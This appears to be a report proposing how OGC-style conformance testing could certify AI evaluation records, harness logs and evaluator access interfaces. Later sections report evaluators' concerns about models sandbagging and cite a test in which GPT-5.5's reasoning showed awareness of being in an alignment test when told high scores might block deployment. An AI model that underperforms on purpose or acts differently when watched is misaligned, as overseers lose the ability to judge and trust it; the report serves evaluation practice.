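# Open Geospatial Consortium conformance testing as a model for certifying AI evaluation interfaces and audit logs

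## What OGC certifies and what AI evaluators exchange

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC) is a membership organisation whose members write open standards for map and location software. It publishes tests for many of those standards and licenses a compliance mark to products that pass. AI evaluation, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave, has no known scheme of this kind, though it has the sort of problem that led to OGC. A developer (a company that builds AI models) and a third-party evaluator (a public or private organisation that tests a model it did not build) may each hold full results for the same model on the same test and still have no safe way to compare them.

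### An exchange that fails

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Every Eval Ever*. They reran fourteen public benchmarks on three open models and compared their results, item by item, with results already released by HELM, an evaluation system from Stanford University. Of the 42 comparisons, 39 worked. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark that uses pairs of product listings from two shops. Each file held 1,000 questions with the same question numbers, but none of those numbers referred to the same question in both files.

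The cause was a different version of pandas, a common data-handling library. HELM builds a table of product pairs, draws a sample from it with a fixed random seed, and numbers the chosen pairs by position. That version put the table's rows in another order, so the same input files, seed and recipe selected different pairs and gave them the same numbers. A program that joined the two files by question number would have matched a model's answer about one pair with its answer about another, without an error message. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they instead joined the files on a hash, a code computed from the text of the question and its reference answer that changes whenever the text does.

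Neither file came from a developer or evaluator with something at stake, but a developer checking an outside evaluator's findings would do the same join and might well trust the numbers.

### How OGC came about

Users of geographic information systems (GIS, software for storing and analysing maps) had a similar complaint in the 1980s. According to OGC's short history of itself, they could share data between systems only through slow, error-prone transfers. GRASS, a GIS package from the US Army Corps of Engineers, was free and had an open data format, but it still could not work properly with other packages. Vendors such as Intergraph and Genasys also lost US federal contracts in the early 1990s because several purchases required software that could read another vendor's proprietary format, and theirs could not.

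Eight organisations founded OGC in 1994 and held its first board meeting on 25 September. They included Intergraph, the Army Corps laboratory that developed GRASS, the US Soil Conservation Service, the University of Arkansas and a research centre at Berkeley, so sellers, users and academics were all involved from the start.

Public money helped OGC start and grow. NASA dates a cooperative agreement with the consortium to 1994 and says its funding let OGC grow and develop its technical governance. OGC (2002) acknowledged in a press release that NASA had provided initial funding to start operations, under an agreement on public use of earth and space science data over the internet. Anyone who plans to copy OGC using only members' fees would be copying the organization at a later stage.

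OGC is now a US-registered non-profit with offices in Belgium and the UK. Its *Celebrating 30 years of service* gives more than 400 members, while its member directory listed 515 in October 2026: 10 strategic, 11 principal and 494 community members. The figures may differ because they use different dates or definitions. The directory classes all ten strategic members, the top tier, as government bodies, among them NASA, the US Geological Survey and Britain's Ordnance Survey. Esri, Google, Hexagon, Oracle and Trimble, several of which compete with one another, are one tier below.

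### A web map request, and the route to a certificate

OGC has approved more than 150 standards. The Web Map Service, published in 2000, was its first for web services, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2005. It defines how a program requests a map image from a server. The request specifies the layers (such as rivers or roads), the drawing style, the coordinate system, the four edges of the area, the image's width and height in pixels, and the file format. Because every server that follows the standard accepts the same parameters under the same parameter names, a program can fetch rivers from one agency's server and roads from another's and overlay them, even if the two servers run different vendors' software.

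The standard has to specify meanings as well as names. In one very common coordinate system, version 1.3.0 puts latitude before longitude, while earlier versions put longitude first. A program that declares version 1.3.0 but still sends longitude first can request Sweden and receive a picture of the Arabian Sea. A test of the server alone would not reveal the mistake, because the request is well formed and the server handles it as the standard requires.

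An OGC standard states requirements, for instance that the picture must have the requested size. An abstract test suite describes in words what a tester must check for each requirement. An executable test suite is the software and test data used to run those checks on a product. If a version of a product passes, its vendor can seek certification, in which OGC confirms the pass and, for a fee, licenses the vendor to use the compliance mark. OGC's *How Our Compliance Program Works* distinguishes certification from registration, in which an implementer only declares that a product uses a standard.

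OGC certifies only that a specific version of a product met specific requirements under specific tests. The certificate does not cover the vendor's other products or the content of the map, so a certified server can still show a road that closed ten years ago.

### What passes between evaluators and developers

The software on the AI side is the evaluation harness, which runs a set of tasks on a model, scores the answers and saves the results. Widely used harnesses include HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They save results in incompatible formats. HELM splits each run across several files. lm-eval-harness writes a results file and, if the user asks, a second file of individual answers. Inspect writes a single log, by default in a compressed binary format that other programs cannot open as plain text. Even Inspect's companion program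 for analysing transcripts needs to be a recent version to read the newer, condensed logs, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*.

Harnesses also differ in how they test, which a score alone doesn't show. Published results for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test of knowledge, include both 63.7 from HELM and 48.8 from lm-eval-harness. Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in harness.

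An evaluation record is a structured file that records who tested which model, how, and with what result. The closest thing to a common format for these records is Every Eval Ever. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026 for both developers and outside evaluators, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Every Eval Ever consists of a schema (a formal list of the fields a file must or may contain), converters for the three harnesses above and for many leaderboards, and a public collection of results. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results drawn from 31 reporting formats.

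One entry in EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* records that Arcadia Impact, marked as a third party, used version 0.3.87 of Inspect to run GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, on the model grok-2-1212. The accuracy was 0.038. The entry also records that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and that higher is better. Readers need the scale to know that 0.038 means 3.8% rather than 0.038%, and they need the direction because a score of 0.31 could be good on a measure of toxic output but bad on a measure of working code.

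Many evaluators report only an overall score. Others also provide instance-level data, which includes the prompt, output and score for each test item. OGC's standards have a rough parallel. The Web Map Service delivers a finished picture, while the Web Feature Service delivers the shapes and positions needed to draw it. Only a recipient with instance-level data could have discovered that the two Entity-Matching files contained different questions.

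An evaluator uses an evaluation interface to reach a developer's model and receive its outputs. The interface is often an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The choice of interface matters because the same model can give different results through different providers or different versions of the serving software. However, the serving platform is blank or marked as unknown for over 98% of the runs in the Every Eval Ever collection.

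An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, kept so that someone else can check it later. It shows how the result in an evaluation record came about, including failed attempts and later corrections. Inspect's logs only partly meet this description. When a user corrects a score with the built-in editing function, the log keeps the earlier value and can record the editor's name and reason. But the software also lets a user change a log's contents directly and save it over the original. That suits a research team keeping track of its own work, but it would not satisfy someone who had reason to distrust the team.

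### What rivals can agree on

OGC's standards are pre-competitive, meaning that rivals cooperate on something they all need and none of them sells as an advantage. Esri and Hexagon compete to sell map software, but neither wins a buyer through the name of a parameter in a map request. OGC's *Technical Committee Policies and Procedures* (2023) gives the reason for the consortium as a common objective "beyond the resources or capabilities of any single organization". Batzner and colleagues similarly argue that everyone needs evaluation infrastructure but no single party has enough incentive to build it.

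A proprietary map format was once a considerable advantage because it could shut other vendors out of a federal contract. Vendors stopped competing on format only after pressure from users with budgets and from vendors who had lost bids. Companies also have commercial reasons to join OGC. In OGC's *Leading the Future of Geospatial Innovation*, Hexagon calls its principal membership "a no-brainer" and says it turns collaboration into a strategic advantage for customers.

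AI developers start from an easier position in one respect, because they do not sell evaluation records. But they compete on scores, and a score can look less impressive when a field in the record shows how many attempts or what special prompting produced it. The contents of a record are more sensitive than its layout. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a position paper, predicts that benchmark creators and developers will resist sharing transcripts, citing trade secrets, privacy and contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data). It proposes anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators restricted access. The layout of a record therefore looks like a fair candidate for a pre-competitive standard, even where the contents must stay confidential.

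The timing of a standard is harder to settle. The same position paper defends today's variety of log formats in the short run, because early agreement might lock in an inferior one, but also holds that reliable log analysis requires interoperable formats. OGC's experience gives some support to the worry about agreeing too early. Parsons, in *Case Study*, lists complexity and a steep learning curve among the traits that kept the early web services from spreading far beyond the GIS community. This criticism comes from inside OGC, whose board Parsons chairs. IEEE's *Open Geospatial Consortium* describes the new family of standards that OGC has been writing since the mid-2010s to replace those services. Still, two decades of usable map requests in the meantime were valuable, and an AI standard might be worthwhile even if it needed replacing after five years.

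### Three questions that need separate answers

Talk of a "certified" evaluation can run together three things:

- Conformance: does a file or product meet the stated requirements of a standard, as shown by tests?
- Interoperability: can two independently built products exchange data and use it correctly?
- Soundness: does the evaluation support the conclusion that someone draws from it?

Software can settle most questions of conformance. The Every Eval Ever validator checks that required fields are present, that numeric fields contain numbers, and that values come from the permitted list. Contributors to Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, wanted to add a top-level field for Drupal data. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking* records that they moved the data into a slot for additional details because the schema does not allow unknown fields at the top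 level. Their files can now pass, but the validator does not check whether other software can use the data in that slot, which is a question of interoperability.

Entity-Matching shows that two files can conform fully to the schema and still lead an importer (software that reads records in the shared format) to pair the wrong questions. The schema requires an identifier and the question text for each item but leaves the hash optional, so an importer may rely on the identifiers and mismatch the items. The lm-eval-harness converter causes a different problem. When it finds no numeric score for an item, it records a score of zero and marks the answer incorrect. The resulting record is valid, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model failed the item or nobody scored it.

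A correctly formatted result can still be unsound. HELM's released results gave the model Pythia-6.9B a score of zero on a benchmark of reasoning in everyday language. Batzner and colleagues found that the model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM was configured to treat as a stop signal, so the harness trimmed every answer to nothing before scoring it. Their rerun through different serving software produced low scores above zero. The original file had no formatting errors, and an importer would have read its blank answers and zero scores correctly. The result was still almost worthless as evidence about the model's reasoning, and finding that out required looking at the answers themselves.

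An evaluation can be careful but not interoperable, for example if it is published as a PDF that no importer can use. Two laboratories can also exchange files successfully in a privately agreed format that no standard describes. OGC tests conformance and hopes that interoperability will follow. Its *How the Standards Program Works* goes further and presents compliance tests as a way to ensure that systems are "reliable and interoperable". The misplaced request for Sweden suggests that this claim is too strong even for maps. The same overstatement would do more harm in AI, because a buyer or regulator who sees a compliance mark on an evaluation tool may take it as a judgment of the model.

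## Choosing the fields of an evaluation record

A shared evaluation record must include everything that someone who did not run the evaluation needs to interpret a score correctly. The main harnesses record much of this information, each in its own format, but papers and leaderboards often omit most of it.

### Three harnesses, three layouts

An Inspect log is JSON, a text format for structured data, usually stored in a binary package. UK AISI lists its main parts: the task and model, the steps and settings of the run, the overall results, token counts, any error, and every test item with its input, output, target answer and score. The log also has a status field. Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes, so a program that reads the scores without checking the status can treat a partial run as complete.

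The binary form typically takes an eighth of the space, which helps when a log runs to several gigabytes. For programs in other languages, Inspect has one command that prints any log as plain JSON and another that prints the schema. Some logs still contain the values "not a number" or "infinity", which Python can read but web browsers' JSON readers cannot. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. For OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, it also keeps the provider's identifier for each request, except in batch mode, so an evaluator can point a developer to the exact call in dispute.

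HELM stores the configuration, the prompts and outputs, the benchmark's name and the score for each item in separate files. The overall scores are in another file, and if it is missing, a converted record may have no overall score. lm-eval-harness groups its results file by kind of information, with the scores of all tasks in one place and their settings in another. It often puts the model's name in a string of comma-separated arguments, so the Every Eval Ever converter has to work out which part is the name.

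So conversion involves guesswork as well as renaming fields, and two converters could produce different results. It would be safer for the harness to write the shared fields itself, because it has access to its own settings.

### One harness for everyone?

If every evaluator used the same framework, that framework's log format would become the standard by default. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator specialising in tests of AI agents, wanted the field to converge on the Inspect framework for sharing tests. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo gave up its own framework after a three-month trial, partly because its staff had found it "quite painful" to port their tests into their partners' frameworks. They also expected Inspect to save them months of work on features such as secure sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent can run code safely), and were impressed that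 its team answered complex questions within minutes or hours.

Apollo Research acknowledged that adopting Inspect would give it less control over design, that new features might arrive more slowly, and that moving its existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Type safety (automatic checks that each value is of the right kind) was also a higher priority in its own framework than in Inspect at the time.

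These are good reasons for an evaluator to adopt Inspect, but they mostly concern writing and running tests. A common harness doesn't help with scores already in papers and on leaderboards, or with a developer that won't give up its internal tools. It would also tie the standard to one product and one team's decisions. OGC's map standards avoid this because any vendor can implement them in its own software.

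### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever leaves the harnesses alone and translates their output. Batzner and colleagues divide the information about each run into five blocks.

| Block | What it holds | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who produced the result, whether it comes from a run or a published document, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer | Required |
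| Model information | The model and its developer, and the hosted service or local software that ran it | Model identity required, the rest optional |
| General configuration | Temperature (which controls how random the outputs are), token limits, stop sequences and similar settings | Optional |
| Evaluation results | Benchmark, source of the dataset, metric, score and uncertainty | Required, except uncertainty |
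| Instance-level data | Prompts, outputs and scores for single items, in a companion file | Optional |

A record must also give the name and version of the harness and the time the record was created. The time of the test is optional. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the schema from July 2026, one contributor notes that this time often isn't available. The omission matters for a model behind an API, because the provider can change how it serves the model without changing the name. An undated score may then describe a setup that nobody can test any more.

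Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected that others could report it in future. Fields that failed any of these conditions went into a slot for additional details or were left out. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally. The conditions keep the schema practical, but a setting that no one yet reports cannot become a field, however much it affects the score.

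The companion file has one line per test item. The line holds the model's output for a single question and answer, or all the messages, including tool calls, for a conversation or an agent's work. Each line must also show how the harness extracted the final answer from the model's text, which helps a reader tell a wrong answer from a right one that the harness missed. The main record can give the companion file's row count and a checksum (a code computed from the file's contents), so an importer can detect missing rows or later changes. OpenEval, a parallel project with more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses, has its own schema, which is organised around items instead of runs. Batzner and colleagues say they are working with such projects to bring the results together.

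The validator warns about probable duplicates but does not reject them, because two honest runs of the same test may look almost identical.

### Fields that change the meaning of a score

LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores show why the harness is a required field. Both scores are valid records in Every Eval Ever, and the harness field shows readers that they are not directly comparable. The problem persists with newer models and benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores for nominally identical evaluations not uncommonly differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

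With agents, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step) can matter even more. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on reproducing the computations in research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% compared with 42.2% with Claude Code. The record has to name the scaffold because no fixed correction could convert one scaffold's scores into the other's.

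The record should also have fields for cost and time. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex averaged 378 seconds and $0.70 per task, while OpenClaw averaged 502 seconds and $1.00.

Sometimes the ambiguity lies in the metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers often use it to check how much damage they have done by compressing a model. The formula is

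perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the total prediction error over the text and N is the number of units in it. One common script counts tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and arrives at 5.47 for Llama-2-7B. lm-eval-harness counts whole words and arrives at 8.79. Batzner and colleagues report that L is the same in both cases. The two results imply about 1.28 tokens per word.

The choice of N also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 by tokens and 12.29 by words. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is about 50% lower than OPT's by tokens but 28% lower by words. Comparing OPT's figure by tokens with Llama's by words would give a difference of 19%. If the field contains only "perplexity", it doesn't rule out any of these three comparisons. This distinction belongs in the metric's identifier, which drew nine open comments in the EvalEval Coalition's review,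 more than any other field.

### What people actually fill in

Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field has a value, averaging over the 31 reporting formats so that each format counts equally:

| Field | Average share of rows with a value |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of test items behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
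| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

The inference platform is missing or unknown in 98% of individual rows, which is far worse than the average over formats. The two figures differ because a few sources dominate the collection. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the row count largely reflects what its entries leave out. Some blanks are also legitimate, because the schema has a separate field for models that evaluators run on their own machines. The average over formats, though still poor, is probably the better guide to reporting habits.

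A reader needs the number of test items to judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the site of Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may not reflect a real advantage. With 1,000 questions and the same percentage score, the interval would shrink to roughly 81% to 85%.

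Even the model name, which is always present, can be spelled inconsistently. The list of most-tested models in Every Eval Ever has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. A search for either spelling would miss about half of the results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a software layer on top of Every Eval Ever. The software maps different spellings to one identifier, adds information about each benchmark from another project, and places every score on a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For instance, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

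That hierarchy fills a gap in the underlying schema. One commenter in the EvalEval Coalition's review complained that an average over a suite of tests has the same structure as a result on a single benchmark, so their software had to guess which was which.

### What official guidance adds

Public bodies have started to write down what evaluators should record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the draft guide NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. Researchers at Princeton University responded that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and urged NIST to give reliability equal standing. If NIST agreed, a record would need a field for how much results vary between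 repeated runs.

*Best Practice* is the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. It is aimed at third-party evaluators, and it builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about records. The table compares it with the settings used in Evaluation Cards' reproducibility check and with the schema of Every Eval Ever.

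| Item | Network guidance | Main input to the Evaluation Cards check | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and similar settings | Document and justify | Yes | Optional |
| Prompt template | Record | Yes | Optional |
| Reasoning effort | Report with the results | Yes, as a "reasoning" field | Optional |
| Provider that served the model | Document, with known serving details | No | Optional |
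| Version of the test software | Record the exact code version | No | Harness version required |
| Safeguards on or off | Document and justify | No | No field of its own at the top level |
| Settings tried and discarded | Keep, with reasons | No | No field of its own at the top level |

The most worrying omission from a record is which safeguards were active during the test. A model may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers or because its safeguards made it refuse, and only in the second case could removing the safeguards raise the score. The settings an evaluator tried and discarded also matter, because reporting the best of thirty prompts is a different test from trying one.

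The converters for HELM and Inspect fill the reasoning field with a flag that shows whether the model reasoned before answering, but not how much. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report the level of reasoning effort, since more effort generally improves performance. It also warns that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests. A complete record therefore makes a rerun possible but doesn't guarantee the same answers.

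The network's guidance doesn't cover agent tests. It refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, so a field for the agent's scaffold has to come from outside the network's list. The guidance does cover tests scored by another AI model, which need further fields. The network wants evaluators to keep the judge model's logs, and ISED adds the judge's prompt and model version.

### Partial records or mandatory fields

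Every Eval Ever deliberately accepts incomplete records. IBM Research, some of whose staff help lead the project, says that allowing blank fields keeps valuable data in the system. Reuel and colleagues made the same choice, arguing that long forms duplicate work and that evaluators have rarely adopted them. They applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic field for reproducing the result, so requiring those fields would have excluded nearly all of the combinations.

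Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the collection to replace the lost data would cost between about $4,000 and $368,000, depending on the model's price and on whether another model grades the answers. They call the low end unrealistic. Even the high end is based on only 20 tokens of output per question and excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, so the true cost would be much higher.

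Fields should be mandatory because developers leave them blank when they are optional. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, Reuel and colleagues found that third parties had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers 0.0%. Developers presumably know their own settings, so they either choose not to report them or aren't in the habit of doing so. A format that accepts blanks does nothing to change that, and it makes results hard to cross-check. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and no one can explain the differences without the settings.

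Making a field mandatory does not guarantee useful content. A contributor who doesn't know the harness can enter "unknown" for both its name and its version, and the record still passes. The EvalEval Coalition's reviewers have not settled whether "unknown" is the right fallback for every kind of field. ISED warns, however, that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Much of the conflict disappears if a strict rule applies only to new results. A harness running a test today can easily record the temperature it requested, but nobody can recover the temperature behind a score in a 2023 paper if it wasn't recorded.

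OGC's standards have a device that suits this situation. A requirements class is a named group of requirements that a product adopts or leaves as a whole. No existing format for evaluation records works this way, but a standard could have a small core class for all records and a stricter class for new runs:

- **Core:** model and developer, benchmark, harness, metric with its denominator and direction, score, and who ran the test.
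- **Reproducible run:** everything in the core, plus the date of the test, the exact software versions, temperature, prompt template, reasoning effort, scaffold, safeguards, provider and number of items. "Unknown" would not count as a value.

Old results could meet the core requirements, and a buyer or regulator could insist on the stricter class. Some fields would still depend on trust. A harness can record which provider it called, but it usually can't tell whether the provider served a compressed version of the model. NIST faced the same choice when planning templates for documenting AI models and datasets, and in its *Extended Outline* (2025) it asked the public which items should be required, recommended or merely informative.

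### When a field is wrong or in dispute

Even a required field can be hard to fill in correctly. For example, the evaluator's relationship to the developer is easy to misrecord when a score comes from a website that collects results from many sources. If the site republishes a developer's own score, the evaluator is the developer, even though the site is an outside party. A proposed fix for one of these sites, LLM Stats, would fill in the field according to who ran the test, but it was still awaiting approval in July 2026. Until contributors agree on this, a filter for independent results may include scores from developers' own tests.

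Every Eval Ever has rules for correcting such errors. Nobody may alter an accepted record, because someone may already have based an analysis on it. A contributor who finds a mistake submits a new record, and the maintainers mark the old one as superseded. They can also mark a record as retracted, with a reason, and keep it available.

Disagreement about the result itself is handled differently. Suppose an agent's developers object that a leaderboard tested it with outdated software. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a newer run. They would not rule on which run is correct. This example is invented because no such dispute had arisen when Batzner and colleagues wrote their paper. Nobody knows how well the rules would work in a dispute with a company whose product launch was at stake.

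Changes to the schema go through a public proposal and review. Maintainers decide by consensus when possible and otherwise by majority, and they record dissenting views in the change log. The July review had 79 comments, all unresolved, which suggests healthy interest but also that the schema is not yet stable enough to certify against.

### Which fields to withhold, and from whom

Some of the information that makes a result checkable is dangerous to publish. ISED's default is to disclose as much as possible, including the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It makes exceptions for datasets with safety-critical content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in training data. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated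 evaluation networks, and the developers or owners of the system.

Applied to the parts of an evaluation record, ISED's principles might work out as follows:

| Part of the record | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, model version, settings, score, uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions about weapons or cyberattacks | Description, perhaps with synthetic examples | After vetting | After vetting, if there is a legitimate need |
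| Working methods for bypassing safeguards | General description | Through a secure channel | Through a secure channel, so that it can fix them |
| Test questions held back to detect training on the test | No | Yes, as their keeper | No |

The last cell is an inference from ISED's concern that developers could use released test questions to generate training data. The developer should therefore receive details of a successful attack but not the held-back questions, so the audiences can't be ranked from least to most access. A single confidentiality level for the whole record would either hide the attack details from the developer or reveal the questions, so the standard has to control access field by field.

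Every Eval Ever isn't yet designed for evaluators who keep their questions secret. Each line of the companion file must include the input, which holds the raw prompt and the reference answer. These evaluators must therefore either omit the whole file, including the outputs and item scores, or replace the prompt with meaningless text. When a field is blank, readers also can't tell whether the evaluator withheld the value or never knew it. A standard could add a distinct "withheld" entry that gives the reason and states who may see the value.

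To keep the questions secret, the file could carry a hash of each question and its answer in place of the text. Two evaluators who already held the same questions could still match their results item by item. Short or predictable questions would be less secure, because anyone who guessed the exact wording and answer could compute the hash and confirm the guess.

ISED's tiers cover what evaluators withhold, but they cover much less of what developers withhold. Developers may treat the settings of a proprietary system as trade secrets and leave those fields blank, even in records they share with an outside evaluator.

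## Specifying evaluator access and audit logs

If an evaluation interface returns a model's settings with every answer, the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the developer to supply them. Currently, private agreements largely determine what an interface returns, what an evaluator can change through it, and what the audit log contains.

### What an interface would have to offer

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a report on a third-party test should include the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, along with the budget of tokens, attempts and time. An evaluator can report these only if the developer discloses them. The table restates OpenAI's list and guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as interface requirements, with some additions. It is an illustration, and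 no known standard contains such a list.

| Item | What the evaluator can set | What the interface reports back |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed version for the whole test | The exact version that answered |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text) | Its wording, or no prompt at all | Any text that the developer added |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, output limit, reasoning effort | The values in force, and any setting the server ignored |
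| Safeguards | Each filter on or off, where the agreement allows | Which filters were active, and whether one intervened |
| Tools | Which tools the model may call | The tools on offer and the calls made |
| Rate limits | A rate agreed before the test | The remaining allowance |
| Errors | Whether the server retries a failed request | Different codes for a refusal, a filter's block, a timeout and an overload |
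| Serving | A fixed setup | Context length (how much text the model can take in) and any compression of the model |

Error codes can change a score. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, a filter blocks 40, and the model answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. With separate codes, the evaluator can report 45% for the protected system and 75% for the questions that reached the model. If blocked questions come back as ordinary empty answers, only the 45% is visible. (The blocked questions may also be harder, so 75% is not an estimate for all 100.)

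Rate limits matter most for agents. A test with 200 tasks, 50 model calls per task and five repeats needs 50,000 calls, which take about 14 hours at 60 calls a minute but almost seven days at five a minute. Token caps have a similar effect. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who must stop at 10 million tokens should report a result for that budget, because the model's limit may be much higher.

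An evaluator may not get the expected model even when the version name is accurate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that compression, software bugs or the wrong chat template (the formatting placed around each message) can degrade a model without anyone noticing. It advises evaluators to run a small set of items first, compare the results with published scores and investigate any large gap. This check should catch many accidents, but it would miss a version that matches the published scores while refusing more often or being weaker in the area being tested.

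### Access that varies from one test to the next

Nobody seems to have published a field-by-field comparison of developers' interfaces, but monitoring software offers some evidence of how they differ. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data, so that one tool can read what another has recorded. Its *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* extend and override its general conventions for generative AI. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 added a guide to calculating Anthropic's input tokens. If a token count needs a rule for a particular developer, a standard interface would have to define its numbers as carefully as its field names.

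Evaluators' own accounts show bigger differences. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, described its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. It also had limited access to information about the model, as Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, noted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received much more:

- the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards
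- the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

In return for sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal team review and approve its post. A technical interface cannot determine who controls publication, but an evaluation record could include a field for disclosing such a right of approval.

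Access to a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a result. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment or lead to unlearning, which removes an ability from the model. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo Research found at least moderate signs in the reasoning that the model knew it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. Apollo Research could not have seen this from the answers alone, which looked reassuring. OpenAI has given Apollo Research and METR reasoning traces since GPT-5.

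A model might also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that external evaluators need access to the model's internals. The argument is strong for some safety tests, but an evaluator measuring ordinary knowledge does not need this access.

Evaluators are often short of time as well. Apollo Research and UK AISI had no more than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The slower agent test above would have taken the whole week, leaving no time to fix a bug and rerun the test.

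### Who has tried to define access

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that includes. AEF-1, a 2025 standard on minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A test suite can't check either requirement until someone lists the specific kinds of access it covers.

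Charnock and colleagues go some way towards one. They propose three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, sometimes with reasoning | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals, such as the probability of each token, and further training on the evaluator's data | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal activity, and training with the evaluator's own objective | Comprehensive |

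These levels help people talk about access, but they are too broad for certification. Raw reasoning and a version without refusals both count as black-box access, so METR's generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol would be classed with access that includes neither. Under the information tiers, a developer discloses the system prompt at the minimal level but the deployed product's sampling settings only at the substantial level, so an evaluator at AL1 may not know whether a test resembles the product. A standard would do better to certify each item separately and let the developer and evaluator agree on the combination.

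Developers may want to limit evaluators' access because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and because an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest APIs that keep the model on the developer's servers, accounts that expire automatically, and audit trails. They acknowledge that these measures take staff time, which companies may not have to spare.

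The most concrete official text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access to a general-purpose model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum latency and throughput, which addresses the rate-limit problem. Access can extend to source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's employees can reach. The developer must remove any technical constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

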